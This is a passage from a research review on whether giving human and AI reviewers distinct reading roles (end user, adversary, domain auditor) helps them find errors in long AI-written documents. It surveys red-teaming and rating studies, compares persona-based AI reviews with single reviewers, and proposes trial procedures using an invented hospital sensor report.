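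The two tasks can't show whether a helper and an attacker notice different errors, because the workers never judged the same text. Each worker held a new conversation and steered it by choosing responses, so the helpful conversations tended to improve and the attack conversations tended to get worse. The researchers thought this difference had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless.

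The attackers also had a goal but not much of a procedure. According to an audit of the data, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), they had no clear guidelines on what counted as harmless. Most tried racist, violent or illegal topics, but some asked innocent questions, such as whether time only flows forward.

Red-teaming has since become a profession, but it often leaves out the end user. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers rarely drew on research about users. One said he tried to "take the user's perspective", but the interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom red-teaming was supposed to protect.

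*PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool that uses personas (short descriptions of imaginary people) to help red-teamers come up with attacks. The eleven professionals who tried it all worked first without AI help, then with a tool based on risk categories, and finally with the personas. Practice and fatigue could therefore affect the comparison, as they could in the NASA study.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

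An assigned role only helps if people can judge from a viewpoint they don't hold. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) tested this by asking people to predict what members of another political group would find offensive. A follow-up, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), compared such predictions with people's own ratings. Republicans agreed with each other more when they predicted another group's reactions than when they gave their own, and so did independents.

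One explanation is that people rely on a shared stereotype of the other group. If so, three raters who all read as "the end user" might overlap more than three real end users would, and might look for problems that real users don't have. Independents also predicted Democrats' ratings more accurately than Republicans did.

*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) assigned each annotator a famous person and asked which of two responses that person would prefer. Many annotators said they felt lost when comparing long paragraphs, and some knew too little about their assigned person. The instructions told them not to overthink and to reject any response that conflicted with the person's ideology. The rule about ideology encourages the stereotyping that the offensive-speech results hint at.

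*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) comes closest to assigning reading roles. Six people compared pairs of AI answers to programming tasks on behalf of one of two personas, a novice who wanted clear explanations or an advanced developer who wanted concise technical answers. Each person judged 12 pairs and used both personas. The researchers randomly sampled the pairs and balanced the personas across raters.

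The raters were told not to judge correctness, and the longest responses had been removed beforehand. Every rater was given a persona, so there was no comparison group without one. Everyone who saw a given pair of responses judged it for the same persona, so pooling their judgments would not combine two viewpoints.

The raters called the task "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several said they had skimmed long responses. They also found it hard to judge technical preferences that they didn't share or understand. They had only a description of the user to guide them, and a reading procedure might have helped.

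Outsiders can sometimes stand in for users quite well, at least on average scores. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared scores from people who had chatted with AI models to scores from outsiders who read the same responses. The averages differed by only 0.4 points (p = 0.82), but the two groups may still have liked different responses. If a user scores two responses 80 and 40 and an outsider scores them 40 and 80, their averages are identical.

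In at least one related project, researchers assigned roles at random, though the participants weren't checking AI output. For *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), volunteers each received a random character and scenario and answered as that character would. The researchers then scored AI models against these answers.

### Experiments without roles

Other experiments have some of the missing features but no reading roles. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, randomly assigned each of 20 people to one of four ways of rating the same eight short texts. Scoring the texts one by one took 26 minutes on average, while comparing them in pairs took 61, and some of the people comparing pairs skimmed. Instructions alone can therefore more than double the reading time, so a test of roles has to keep the amount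 of reading equal.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) measured how accurately 34 students identified flaws in software requirements, such as contradictory numbers, and found that help from a language model lowered their accuracy. The experiment shows that researchers still run scored inspections with groups of a practical size, although these students were not judging long AI outputs.

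In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 experienced evaluators counted errors in plans for handling research data. They reported an average of 2.3 errors in the plans written by a GPT model and 7.0 in those written by people. Only three evaluators recognized the GPT plans as AI-written. The GPT plans may have been better, or the evaluators may have missed some errors because the writing was fluent. Planting errors in the plans would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

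### How the studies compare

The table covers the studies that come closest on roles, along with Popp and colleagues' experiment on rating methods.

| Study | People judge AI output | Random roles | Long outputs | Known errors | Equal reading without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chiang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
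| Nagda and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| *From Feelings to Metrics* | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
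| *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Popp and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |

"Partly" under random roles means the researchers gave raters a task or viewpoint but didn't randomly assign them to roles. The offensive-speech study gets partial credit for its comparison because it also includes ratings people made on their own behalf.

### What the search covered

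The claim that nobody has run the full experiment rests on a search on December 6, 2026. It consisted of eleven queries in arXiv, an online collection of research papers, and one in PubMed, which indexes medical research. The arXiv queries included:

- perspective-based reading for evaluating language-model outputs, with human raters assigned stakeholder roles
- perspective-based reading experiments on AI-generated requirements or code
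- human red-teamers assigned personas or attack roles, with a randomized comparison
- annotators assigned a persona who judge which response better serves it
- lay and physician raters of long answers
- patient actors and specialist physicians who rate consultations separately
- separate crowdworker datasets for helpfulness and red-teaming
- raters who predict how other users, or members of another political group, would rate something

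The PubMed query looked for chatbot answers that clinicians and lay people or patients had rated separately.

This search could easily have missed a study. It didn't cover the general web, and many papers on human-computer interaction, psychology and auditing appear only in other collections. Researchers in those fields may also call a reading role a "lens" or a "review assignment", for example. AI companies may have run similar experiments on their own raters without publishing them.

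*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses past exercises and controlled simulations to study how instructions affect red-teaming. It is unclear whether the simulations randomly assigned different instructions to people. If they did, the paper would come closer to testing randomly assigned roles than most of the studies in the table. It would still need long outputs with known errors to show whether roles help a team find more of them.

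## Language-model reviewers given separate roles

Researchers have also given language-model reviewers different roles and compared what the reviewers found in long documents. A model can review a document twice without the first review affecting the second, so researchers can measure how much two reviews with the same setup differ by chance.

In a 2026 experiment, a model reviewed software designs in up to 19 ways and rarely reported the same defect twice, but the experiment did not check whether the reported defects were real. In another experiment that year, a review by several personas found fewer planted errors than one ordinary reviewer and took five times as long. The two results are compatible, because reviews can produce different findings without catching more real errors.

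### Nineteen lenses on twelve designs

*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a software development method in which an AI model drafts a design and then looks for flaws in it using up to 19 "lenses", each a question aimed at one class of failure. For the security lens, the model asks how an attacker could exploit the design with the least effort. For the assumptions lens, it asks what the design assumes without saying so. Seven lenses apply to every project, and the other twelve only where they are relevant. Under the method's rule, a lens should be included only if it exposes failures that no other lens detects.

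Moreira cites PBR as the closest precedent for the lenses and the Lund result as a reason to expect them to overlap. But across twelve projects, the model reported 1,100 findings and sorted them into 1,029 distinct defects. On average, only 11% of a lens's defects overlapped with those of other lenses, and every lens found some defects that no other lens did. The assumptions and architecture lenses, which the analysis plan had named as the pair most likely to overlap, had no defects in common.

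The count of distinct defects depends on who decides that two findings are the same. The model that wrote the findings marked 71 pairs as duplicates, while the most lenient of three outside evaluators marked 340. When Moreira merged every pair that anyone had marked, 668 defects remained. By that count, 39% of the findings repeated another one, compared with 6% by the model's count. Even after the merging, each lens had found some defects that no other lens found.

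That test is easy to pass. The lenses averaged 58 findings each, so a lens could duplicate nine-tenths of its findings and still have about six of its own. Moreira acknowledges that almost no lens would fail the test and puts more weight on the low average overlap.

The paper reports no check that the findings were real defects. A lens that invented problems would look very distinctive, because other lenses would be unlikely to invent the same ones. Moreira also repeated the critique within each project only after the model had revised the design, so no lens was run twice on the same design. We therefore can't tell how many of a lens's exclusive findings came from its question and how many would have appeared if the model had tried again.

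### How much identical reviews differ

Other experiments suggest that repeating the same review produces many exclusive findings. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, for possible bugs. The scans produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. Each scan therefore had an average of 5.5 findings that no other scan produced, so ten copies of the same reviewer could easily have passed Moreira's test.

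Exclusive findings also seem to be the least reliable. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared five identical scans with a reference list of vulnerabilities. 85% of the listed vulnerabilities that the models found appeared in all five scans, while half of the findings that weren't on the list appeared in only one. Some of those unlisted findings may have been real, but they count as much as confirmed errors in a tally of exclusive findings.

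Still, chance variation probably can't explain all of the low overlap between lenses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 AI-written pieces, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the same model with the same instructions typically shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings. For findings in the Snyk experiment that weren't on the reference list, the published counts imply an overlap of about 37%. No two of Moreira's lenses shared more than 10%.

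The lenses therefore probably directed the model to different subjects. This is consistent with the Lund result, because the designers, testers and users at Lund all modeled the same functions, whereas a question about regulations has little to do with one about performance. Moreira's lenses are closer to the error classes of defect-based reading than to the stakeholder roles of PBR.

If the model could see what it had reported under earlier lenses, it may have avoided repeating itself, which would also have reduced the overlap. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Parsa and Rezaei had a model write 512 criticisms of each of ten research papers, in separate batches with assigned personas. Only 13% of the criticisms were distinct. In a second version, they gave the model a list of the criticisms it had already made and rejected any repeats,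 so all 512 were distinct by design.

The second version also covered 79% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, compared with 45% for the first, though it processed five times as much text. The two versions differed in several ways, so the ban on repeats may not account for all of the improvement. But personas alone clearly hadn't prevented repetition. When Parsa and Rezaei assigned narrower personas with fixed quotas, the share of criticisms rejected as repeats rose from 37% to 75%. They say it is unproven that personas improve coverage.

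### Google's persona review against a single reviewer

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) tested a persona review on documents with known errors. The review comes from a Google tool in which a developer works out a design in a long conversation with one AI session, called the elephant. New sessions, called goldfish, then review the finished document without having seen the conversation. In five stages, they review it at a high level, explain it back, criticize the technical details, review it at a high level again and check whether it is ready to build. The tool merges their reports into one for the developer.

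Farrag took 47 public design documents and had an AI model plant nine defects in each, along with a scripted version of the conversation behind the design. There were three defects of each type:

- **Omitted decisions.** The developer and the AI had agreed on something that the document no longer mentioned, such as turning off disk writes during tests.
- **Conflicts with the conversation.** The document contradicted an agreement recorded only in the conversation. For example, the developer wanted pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document said five minutes.
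- **Visible defects.** The document was wrong on its own terms, for example because it promised ten events and then listed twelve.

The single reviewers used Anthropic's Opus, the same AI model as the persona review. Each began in a new session with one request that named the kinds of defects to look for. Farrag ran this review three times on every document, whereas Moreira's experiment had no repeat runs.

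| | Omitted decisions | Conflicts with the conversation | Visible defects | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona review | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% | 44.9% |
| One reviewer | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% | 50.4% |
| Three identical reviewers, pooled | 69.5% | 0.7% | 92.9% | 54.4% |
| One reviewer with the conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 93.5% |

(The pooled figures for each type, and the last figure in the bottom row, are calculated from the published counts.)

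The persona review typically took 9.0 minutes, and the single reviewer took 1.8. Even three single reviews run one after another took less time than one persona review.

The totals understate the gap because they include conflicts that hardly any reviewer could find without seeing the conversation. Farrag had deliberately excluded conflicts that were visible in the document alone. Without the conflicts, the persona review found 67% of the remaining defects, one reviewer found 75%, and three pooled reviewers found 81%.

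The single reviewer's advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures. AI judges decided whether each report had identified a planted defect, and Farrag changed their instructions after the first 12 documents. Under the earlier instructions, the persona review still did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. The single reviewer had also been given a list of what to look for. Without that list, it found 49.2% of the defects, still more than the persona review, though again the difference was clear only under the later judging instructions. It is safer to conclude that the persona review showed no advantage than that personas make a reviewer worse.

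The persona review did find a few omitted decisions that repetition missed. All three single reviewers missed the same 43 of the 141 omitted decisions, and the persona review found nine of these, or 21%. When two single reviewers had missed an omitted decision, a third found it only 8% of the time. The judges sometimes gave credit for defects that didn't exist, which might account for one or two of the nine. Farrag ran the persona review only once per document, so it may have found some of the rest by chance.

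These extra defects were too few to justify the time the persona review would take as a second review. Together, the persona review and one single review would have found between 53% and 56% of the defects, depending on which of the three single reviews was used. The three single reviews together found 54.4% in about half the time.

The experiment tested a whole tool, which also divided the review into stages and merged the results, so it can't show what the personas contributed by themselves. To isolate their effect, Farrag would have needed to test the same five stages without personas.

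### What the merged report left out

Comparing the persona review's 44.9% with the pooled reviewers' 54.4% isn't entirely fair, because the persona review ended in one report with about 21 findings, while the pool kept everything the three single reviewers reported, about 69 findings including duplicates.

When Farrag pooled the stage reports with the final one, the persona review's coverage rose to 52.0%. The stage reports apparently listed 30 planted defects that the developer would not have seen in the final report. On this more equal comparison, the persona review was only 2.4 points behind the three single reviewers.

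Part of the increase may be false credit, since longer lists give judges more chances to see a match. Farrag included imaginary defects to measure this. The judges credited the final reports with 11 of 282 imaginary defects and the pooled reports with 24. If they were equally generous with real defects, about 11 of the 30 recovered defects would be false matches. That would leave about 19 that the stages found but the merged report left out.

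Parsa and Rezaei found a much larger loss when they shortened a list. Their 256 criticisms per paper covered 79% of the issues human reviewers raised, weighted by seriousness. A list of 32 could have kept all of that coverage if the selector had known which issues mattered to the human reviewers. Models that chose criticisms using only the paper retained just 40% to 44%.

Most of the loss came from choosing one criticism to represent each group of similar ones. In about half the groups that contained a human reviewer's issue, only one criticism captured it, so choosing any other lost the issue. Merging reports from human raters could lose issues in the same way. If an end user reports that a recommended dose is confusing and a domain auditor reports that it is ten times too high, a merged finding that the dosage section needs clarification would omit the tenfold error.

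Merging doesn't have to lose this many errors. The pairs of programmers at Bosch lost very few in their meetings, where they could explain to each other what they meant. A model that merges written reports has only the text of those reports.

### What the reviewer had to read

The largest effect in Farrag's experiment came from giving a single reviewer the drafting conversation, not from personas. This raised detection of omitted decisions from 62.4% to 94.8%, and detection of conflicts from almost nothing to 98.3%. It made practically no difference to detection of defects that were visible in the document.

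An omission is hard to find because the document contains no incorrect text. A reader can sometimes infer that something is missing. For example, if a design requires the program to log events to disk, a careful reader might ask how the tests will avoid doing so. That kind of inference was enough to find most of the omitted decisions, but many others left no such clue. A reader who has the conversation can check whether each decision appears in the document. Of the 43 omitted decisions that the document-only reviewer missed every time, the reviewer with the conversation found an average of 85% per review.

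Farrag's scripts made this comparison fairly easy because they stated each decision clearly and most were about 2,000 words long. For 15 documents, Farrag also tried scripts of about 10,000 words, and the reviewer still found 92% of the omissions. Real conversations can be harder because people change their minds and leave agreements implicit. The prompt also presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, which may have affected how carefully the model used it.

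Extra material doesn't help with every kind of error. In Song's experiment, some reviewers saw the original request for the code or document and others saw only the result. Seeing the request made little difference, and the two weaker models did slightly better without it. In Farrag's experiment, seeing the conversation helped because two-thirds of the planted defects departed from it.

In a test of reading roles, the effect of a role is easy to confuse with the effect of the reading material that comes with it. A domain auditor would naturally receive the sources behind an AI-written report, while an end user might see only the report. If the auditor then found more unsupported claims, the sources alone might explain the difference, because an end user with the same sources might have found those claims too.

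### A three-persona panel and two debating systems

A comparison can't isolate the effect of roles if one side also does more reading. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, reports that one review session covered 57% of the defects in five in-house documents, while a panel of three personas in separate sessions covered 84%. The panel read each document three times and the single reviewer once.

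Three identical sessions might have done as well as the panel. If each found 57% of the defects independently, together they would find 92%. But identical reviews aren't independent, and in Farrag's experiment pooling three of them raised coverage by only a relative 8% or so. The same relative increase would take Kwon's figure from 57% to 62%. The panel's 84% falls between these two estimates, so the personas may have helped a lot or not at all.

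In Kwon's other experiments, an early advantage for a structured review protocol disappeared on retesting. In the first experiment, the protocol fully identified two of eight known defects and a one-sentence prompt identified none. Kwon then repeated the comparison in separate sessions, with a grader who didn't know which prompt had produced each review. This time the protocol identified 6 out of 24 and the one-sentence prompt 5. In a later test with 184 reviews, the protocol did no better than the one-sentence prompt.

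Song's results also show why the second reviewer's ability matters. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors between them, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The GPT-5.4 review alone also found 64, so the mixed pair's lead may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. The mixed pair's advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only four percentage points and could have been due to chance.

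The idea of giving AI judges different personas is older than these experiments. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, had models debate which of two chatbot answers was better. Their comparison included something that most later ones lack, a debate between models that all had the same role. Using GPT-3.5, they measured how often the verdict matched the majority of human raters on 80 questions:

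| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One model | 53.8% |
| Two models with the same role | 53.8% |
| Two models with different roles | 60.0% |

Chan and colleagues concluded that different roles were essential, but the gain was five questions. In another comparison, three models with different roles reached only 55% agreement with human preferences when they answered simultaneously instead of taking turns. Because the experiment measured agreement with human preferences, it doesn't show whether different roles help models find more errors.

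*Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a less arbitrary way to create personas. Its system, MAJ-EVAL, searches research papers for the concerns of people affected by a task, such as parents and teachers, and turns these concerns into detailed personas. Models with similar personas debate in groups, and the system averages their scores. The researchers tested it on 70 question-and-answer pairs for children's stories and 102 summaries of medical research.

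MAJ-EVAL's scores matched expert ratings better than those of a single AI judge or ChatEval on most measures. Detailed personas also worked better than one-line role descriptions, which supports the view that a useful role needs more than a label. But the experiment had no equally large group of models without roles, so MAJ-EVAL's advantage may come from averaging more scores, which can improve agreement by canceling out noise. The educational personas also did relatively poorly at judging grammar. Chen and colleagues suggest that these personas prioritized what children would learn. A similarly narrow focus could make a specialist miss ordinary errors.

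Role labels can change the scores a model gives. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *PeerCheck* that one model gave research papers a score of 8 much more often when told to act as a PhD student than when given no role. This doesn't show that the role improved the scores or helped the model detect anything new in the papers.

### From models to people

Model experiments are most informative about people when the result depends on what reviewers are given or on how their findings are combined and counted. A human rater can't check a report against a conversation that nobody provided, however well the rater plays a role. Merging three lists of errors can lose some of the errors, whether people or models wrote the lists. If reviewers are scored by how many findings they alone reported, false alarms raise the count in either case.

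The results from language models are much weaker evidence of how much roles would help people. Three reviews by one model come from the same training and knowledge, so they tend to repeat each other. People already differ in knowledge, habits and patience, and the journal reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues overlapped little even without roles. Roles may therefore remove less duplication among people than among copies of a model.

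Roles may also help people more than they help models. A person has limited time and attention, and may do better with a narrow task than with an instruction to look for everything, while a model can already read a long document quickly and has some knowledge of every role. But people can get bored, ignore the procedure or return to their usual habits, as some of the NASA developers did, so testing a role on a model won't show how many people would stick to it for two hours.

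People and models also tend to flag different things. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and a pool of AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same research papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that human and model reviews shared several major themes but differed in emphasis. Model reviews more often criticized weak experimental comparisons, while human reviews more often criticized missing analysis of computing costs.

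In Kwon's experiment, a quality engineer noticed that one document seemed to stop partway through, had inconsistent formatting and contained placeholders where working code should have been. The AI reviewers missed all three problems in every run, with both the structured protocol and the simple prompt. A researcher who used only models to choose roles for human raters might conclude that nobody needed to look for such problems, or that a role designed to find them didn't work.

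## Turning end user, adversary and domain auditor into reading procedures

Reading roles need written procedures before anyone can test them on AI output. The tester in the original PBR experiment wrote a test for each requirement, and raters of AI output would need similar tasks. Basili and colleagues also wanted each technique to suit a particular kind of document and cover a definite part of it, so that the techniques together cover the whole. The three procedures below are untried illustrations built around an invented example.

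### A report on a hospital purchase

A hospital is considering wearable sensors for its general wards. The sensors track each patient's heart rate and breathing and alert a nurse when something looks wrong. The purchasing committee asks an AI research system whether to buy them and what the total cost would be over five years, including supplies. The system searches the web and writes a 30-page report that recommends the purchase.

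*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar real case. A Canadian province paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report on health care, and a local news outlet found that some of the report's cost-effectiveness conclusions rested on made-up academic papers. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

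### The end user

The end user tries to make the decision. Before opening the report, this rater reads the committee's request and lists the facts that a decision needs. The rater then fills in a purchase form from the report alone: which wards get sensors, what they cost each year, and who answers the alerts. Wherever the report doesn't supply an entry, or supplies two that conflict, the rater records the page and the problem. The rater hands in the list, the form and these notes, and answers five questions along the way:

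1. Does the report contain every fact on your list, in a form you can use?
2. Could a colleague read the same passage and decide differently?
3. Do the patients and staff in the evidence resemble yours?
4. Does your budget include everything the hospital would have to pay for?
5. What would you have to guess before signing?

The list comes first because an omitted fact leaves nothing in the text to notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI models that compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models did little better than chance at detecting omissions. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

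### The adversary

A rater in the adversary role lists the five claims that the recommendation depends on most and ranks them by how much harm would follow if they were false. Starting at the top, the rater writes a short, realistic case in which the claim fails, then searches the report for anything that rules the case out. The rater hands in the ranked claims and the written cases.

1. Who would be harmed if this claim were false, and how badly?
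2. What has to be true for it to hold in this hospital?
3. Does the report mention that condition, and does the recommendation respect it?
4. Does anyone who supplied the evidence profit if the hospital believes it?
5. Would you still buy the sensors if the benefit were half as large?

### The domain auditor

The auditor traces claims to their sources. A long report can contain hundreds of claims, so this rater checks a sample. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims in AI research reports by importance. The highest-ranked are "backbone" claims, without which the main conclusion would collapse. Its example quotas take 40% of the sample from backbone claims and 35% from claims that directly support them.

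The auditor should also favor claims that combine several sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined the components of AI research systems separately and found that Nvidia's AI-Q had a mistake rate of 3.8% for extracts from single documents and 62.0% for summaries of everything a search had returned. The sample should also include some sentences without citations because, as *DEER* (2025) points out, their sources may appear earlier in the report.

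The auditor produces a table. For each claim, they copy in the relevant passage from the source, add a verdict, and recompute any figure.

1. Does the source exist, and did the named authors write it?
2. Does the passage support the whole claim, including its conditions?
3. Do the figures use the same units and denominators?
4. If the claim has no citation, what earlier passage supports it?
5. Does the claim follow the conventions of the field?

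The last question needs expertise in the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a field. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when two limits had both passed, although either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Each experiment used only five short functions.

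### Three planted errors

Suppose an experimenter plants three errors in the sensor report:

- **A missing cost.** The five-year total leaves out replacement sensors, although the product description mentions that each sensor lasts five days.
- **A dropped condition.** In the main trial, a dedicated nurse watched the alerts day and night. The trial's description on page 11 includes this, but the recommendation promises the same benefit with the hospital's current staff.
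- **A changed denominator.** The trial found eight fewer emergency transfers to intensive care per 1,000 admissions. The report gives the figure as eight per 100.

These kinds of error are realistic. Experts who reviewed AI drafts for *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) found wrong values, such as 11 hours instead of 7, and missing results for control groups. Huang and colleagues planted errors much like the second and third. They changed "one ARG [antibiotic resistance gene] per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300, and called one of several factors in language learning the "primary" one.

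The end user should catch the missing cost at the supplies line, because there is no figure to enter. The auditor could easily miss it, since the remaining costs add up correctly. The adversary would probably find it only by attacking the budget.

To attack the promised benefit, the adversary might imagine one nurse with 12 patients at 3 a.m. and two alerts at once. Looking for evidence that this would be safe, the adversary would reach the passage on page 11 about the dedicated nurse. But the end user has to write down who will answer the alerts, and may find the same passage. An auditor who opens the trial may notice the dedicated nurse too.

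The auditor is responsible for finding the changed denominator. In the trial, transfers fell from 40 to 32 per 1,000 admissions, a reduction of 8 per 1,000, which is a tenth of the figure in the report. An end user could also catch this error without opening the trial. If the hospital has 10,000 admissions and 400 emergency transfers a year, the report implies that the sensors would prevent 800 transfers, twice as many as occur.

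| Planted error | End user | Adversary | Domain auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cost | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Dropped condition | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| Changed denominator | Possible, with the hospital's own figures | Unlikely | Likely, if the claim is in the sample |

The auditor's chance of checking the changed figure depends heavily on how claims are sampled. Suppose the report has 300 claims, 20 of them backbone claims, and the changed figure is one of the 20. A random sample of 40 claims would include it 13% of the time. With the quotas above, 16 of the 40 would be backbone claims, and the chance rises to 80%. If the auditor has time for only ten claims, four of them backbone claims, the chance falls to 20%.

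The table is a set of predictions, and the overlaps could be larger in practice, as they were at Lund. An experimenter who writes both the procedures and the errors can make any role look necessary. Someone who hasn't seen the procedures should choose the errors, preferably from mistakes in real AI reports.

Planting an omission is difficult because the omitted fact may also appear elsewhere in the text. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the study's checks. If the cost of replacement sensors remained in an appendix, the omission would become a contradiction, which any careful reader might notice.

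### What the two kinds of document share

The sensor report is about as long as the NASA requirements documents, and people with different jobs will depend on it. Both kinds of document can contain gaps, contradictions, ambiguous sentences and wrong units. The tester's questions about missing information and correct values would need little change to suit the report. An error in either kind of document becomes more expensive once someone has acted on it. These similarities make the transfer worth testing, but there are also important differences.

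### Fluent text

An awkward sentence in a requirements document can be a sign that its writer hadn't settled the matter. AI text offers fewer such signs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-written research will be harder to spot than human ones, because they may not resemble the mistakes reviewers know and because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct. The paper does not measure this, but Huang and colleagues have relevant data.

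In one study, PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included 143 unmarked ones with known answers, 120 of which were planted errors. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, yet they judged only 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The published counts imply that the specialists missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

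The specialists worked claim by claim, much as the domain auditor would, so active work doesn't guarantee that a reader will catch an error. If the auditor did as well as the specialists on the changed denominator, an 80% chance of sampling it would mean a 43% to 58% chance of catching it. The specialists later reached 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and reasons. Better evidence may therefore help an auditor more than a better role description, although seeing the same claims repeatedly could also have helped the specialists.

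People do catch some errors in text that reads well. In an audit of AI-drafted emergency notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented procedure, the application of a splint and dressing. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. But this was a single error, and a false statement about a patient's treatment may be easier to notice than a wrong denominator.

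The fluency of AI outputs is a stronger reason to give raters something to do besides read than to give each rater a different task. The best argument for dividing the work is fatigue. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, checkers lost focus over long sessions, and a single difficult claim could take hours. Assigning roles makes each rater's job smaller, though giving each rater ten pages to check would also do that.

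### Errors that only outside sources reveal

Readers can find many defects in a requirements document by comparing its parts, but nothing inside the sensor report would reveal a convincing invented trial. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 AI-invented citations, 66 of them complete fabrications, in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Because the study began with citations that had already passed review, it can't show how often reviewers catch them, only that several expert readers can all miss an error that a search might have exposed.

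These errors strongly favor having an auditor, but not necessarily a mixed team. If most serious errors are in the sources, three auditors with separate samples could check three times as many claims as one, while an end user and an adversary might never open a source. Without the drafting conversation, Farrag's AI reviewers almost never found conflicts with the original request, so giving every rater the request may matter more than giving each one a different role.

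### Missing information

Omissions are common in AI summaries. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

The evidence on how often people miss omissions is mixed. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study of 75 reviews, found that clinicians checking AI medical summaries caught about half of the omissions without help. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. AI reviewers may have more trouble with them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that several AI systems together caught 93, and that all seven they missed were omissions.

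Some omissions also don't matter much. When the emergency physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items as the AI drafts 58% of the time. An end user who is trying to make a decision can tell which gaps are serious, because some of them prevent the decision. That favors the end-user role, but a list of required facts might work just as well without a role, as the targeted security guide did when compared with the attacker procedure.

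### No agreed list of defects

NASA's reviewers had years of past problems to guide their usual reading. Researchers have only begun to collect such problems for AI reports, and different studies sort them differently. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) derives 14 kinds of failure from 1,000 reports and groups them under reasoning, retrieval and generation. Huang and colleagues instead use the stages of collecting evidence, analyzing it and generalizing from it.

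This favors roles over checklists for now, because a rater who tries to use a report can run into a problem that isn't on any checklist. The advantage should shrink as checklists improve.

It also makes the benefit of roles harder to see. Of the claims that Huang and colleagues had not deliberately falsified, 27% were unsupported. The figure for a whole report is probably lower, because they sampled important and risky claims. But the sensor report could still easily contain real errors besides the three planted ones, and raters would get no credit for finding those if the score counted only the planted errors.

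### Readers who won't build anything

A tester who writes tests from a requirements document can run them later on the finished program. Less of the work that raters do on the sensor report can be reused. The committee can use the end user's form, and the auditor's table can accompany the report, but the adversary's imaginary night shift may have no further use. Raters who see no point in an exercise may rush it. This counts against assigning roles, because the work takes extra time and seems artificial.

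AI-written code is an exception, because people will run it, maintain it and attack it. Moreira recounts how the security researcher Matt Palmer scanned 1,645 applications built with Lovable, an AI coding tool. In 170 of them, missing or faulty access rules exposed sensitive data such as home addresses and payment details. An application like that can work perfectly for its intended user, so a rater in the end-user role might well approve it. A rater in the adversary role who tried to open another customer's records would find the fault.

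## Confounds to avoid, and the comparison groups that remove them

Three raters who read the sensor report as end user, adversary and domain auditor might find more planted errors than three colleagues who read it without roles the week before. The roles could explain the difference, but so could more time, clearer instructions, more practice, more relevant expertise, more source documents, or scoring by people who wanted the raters with roles to do better.

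### Time, instructions and active work

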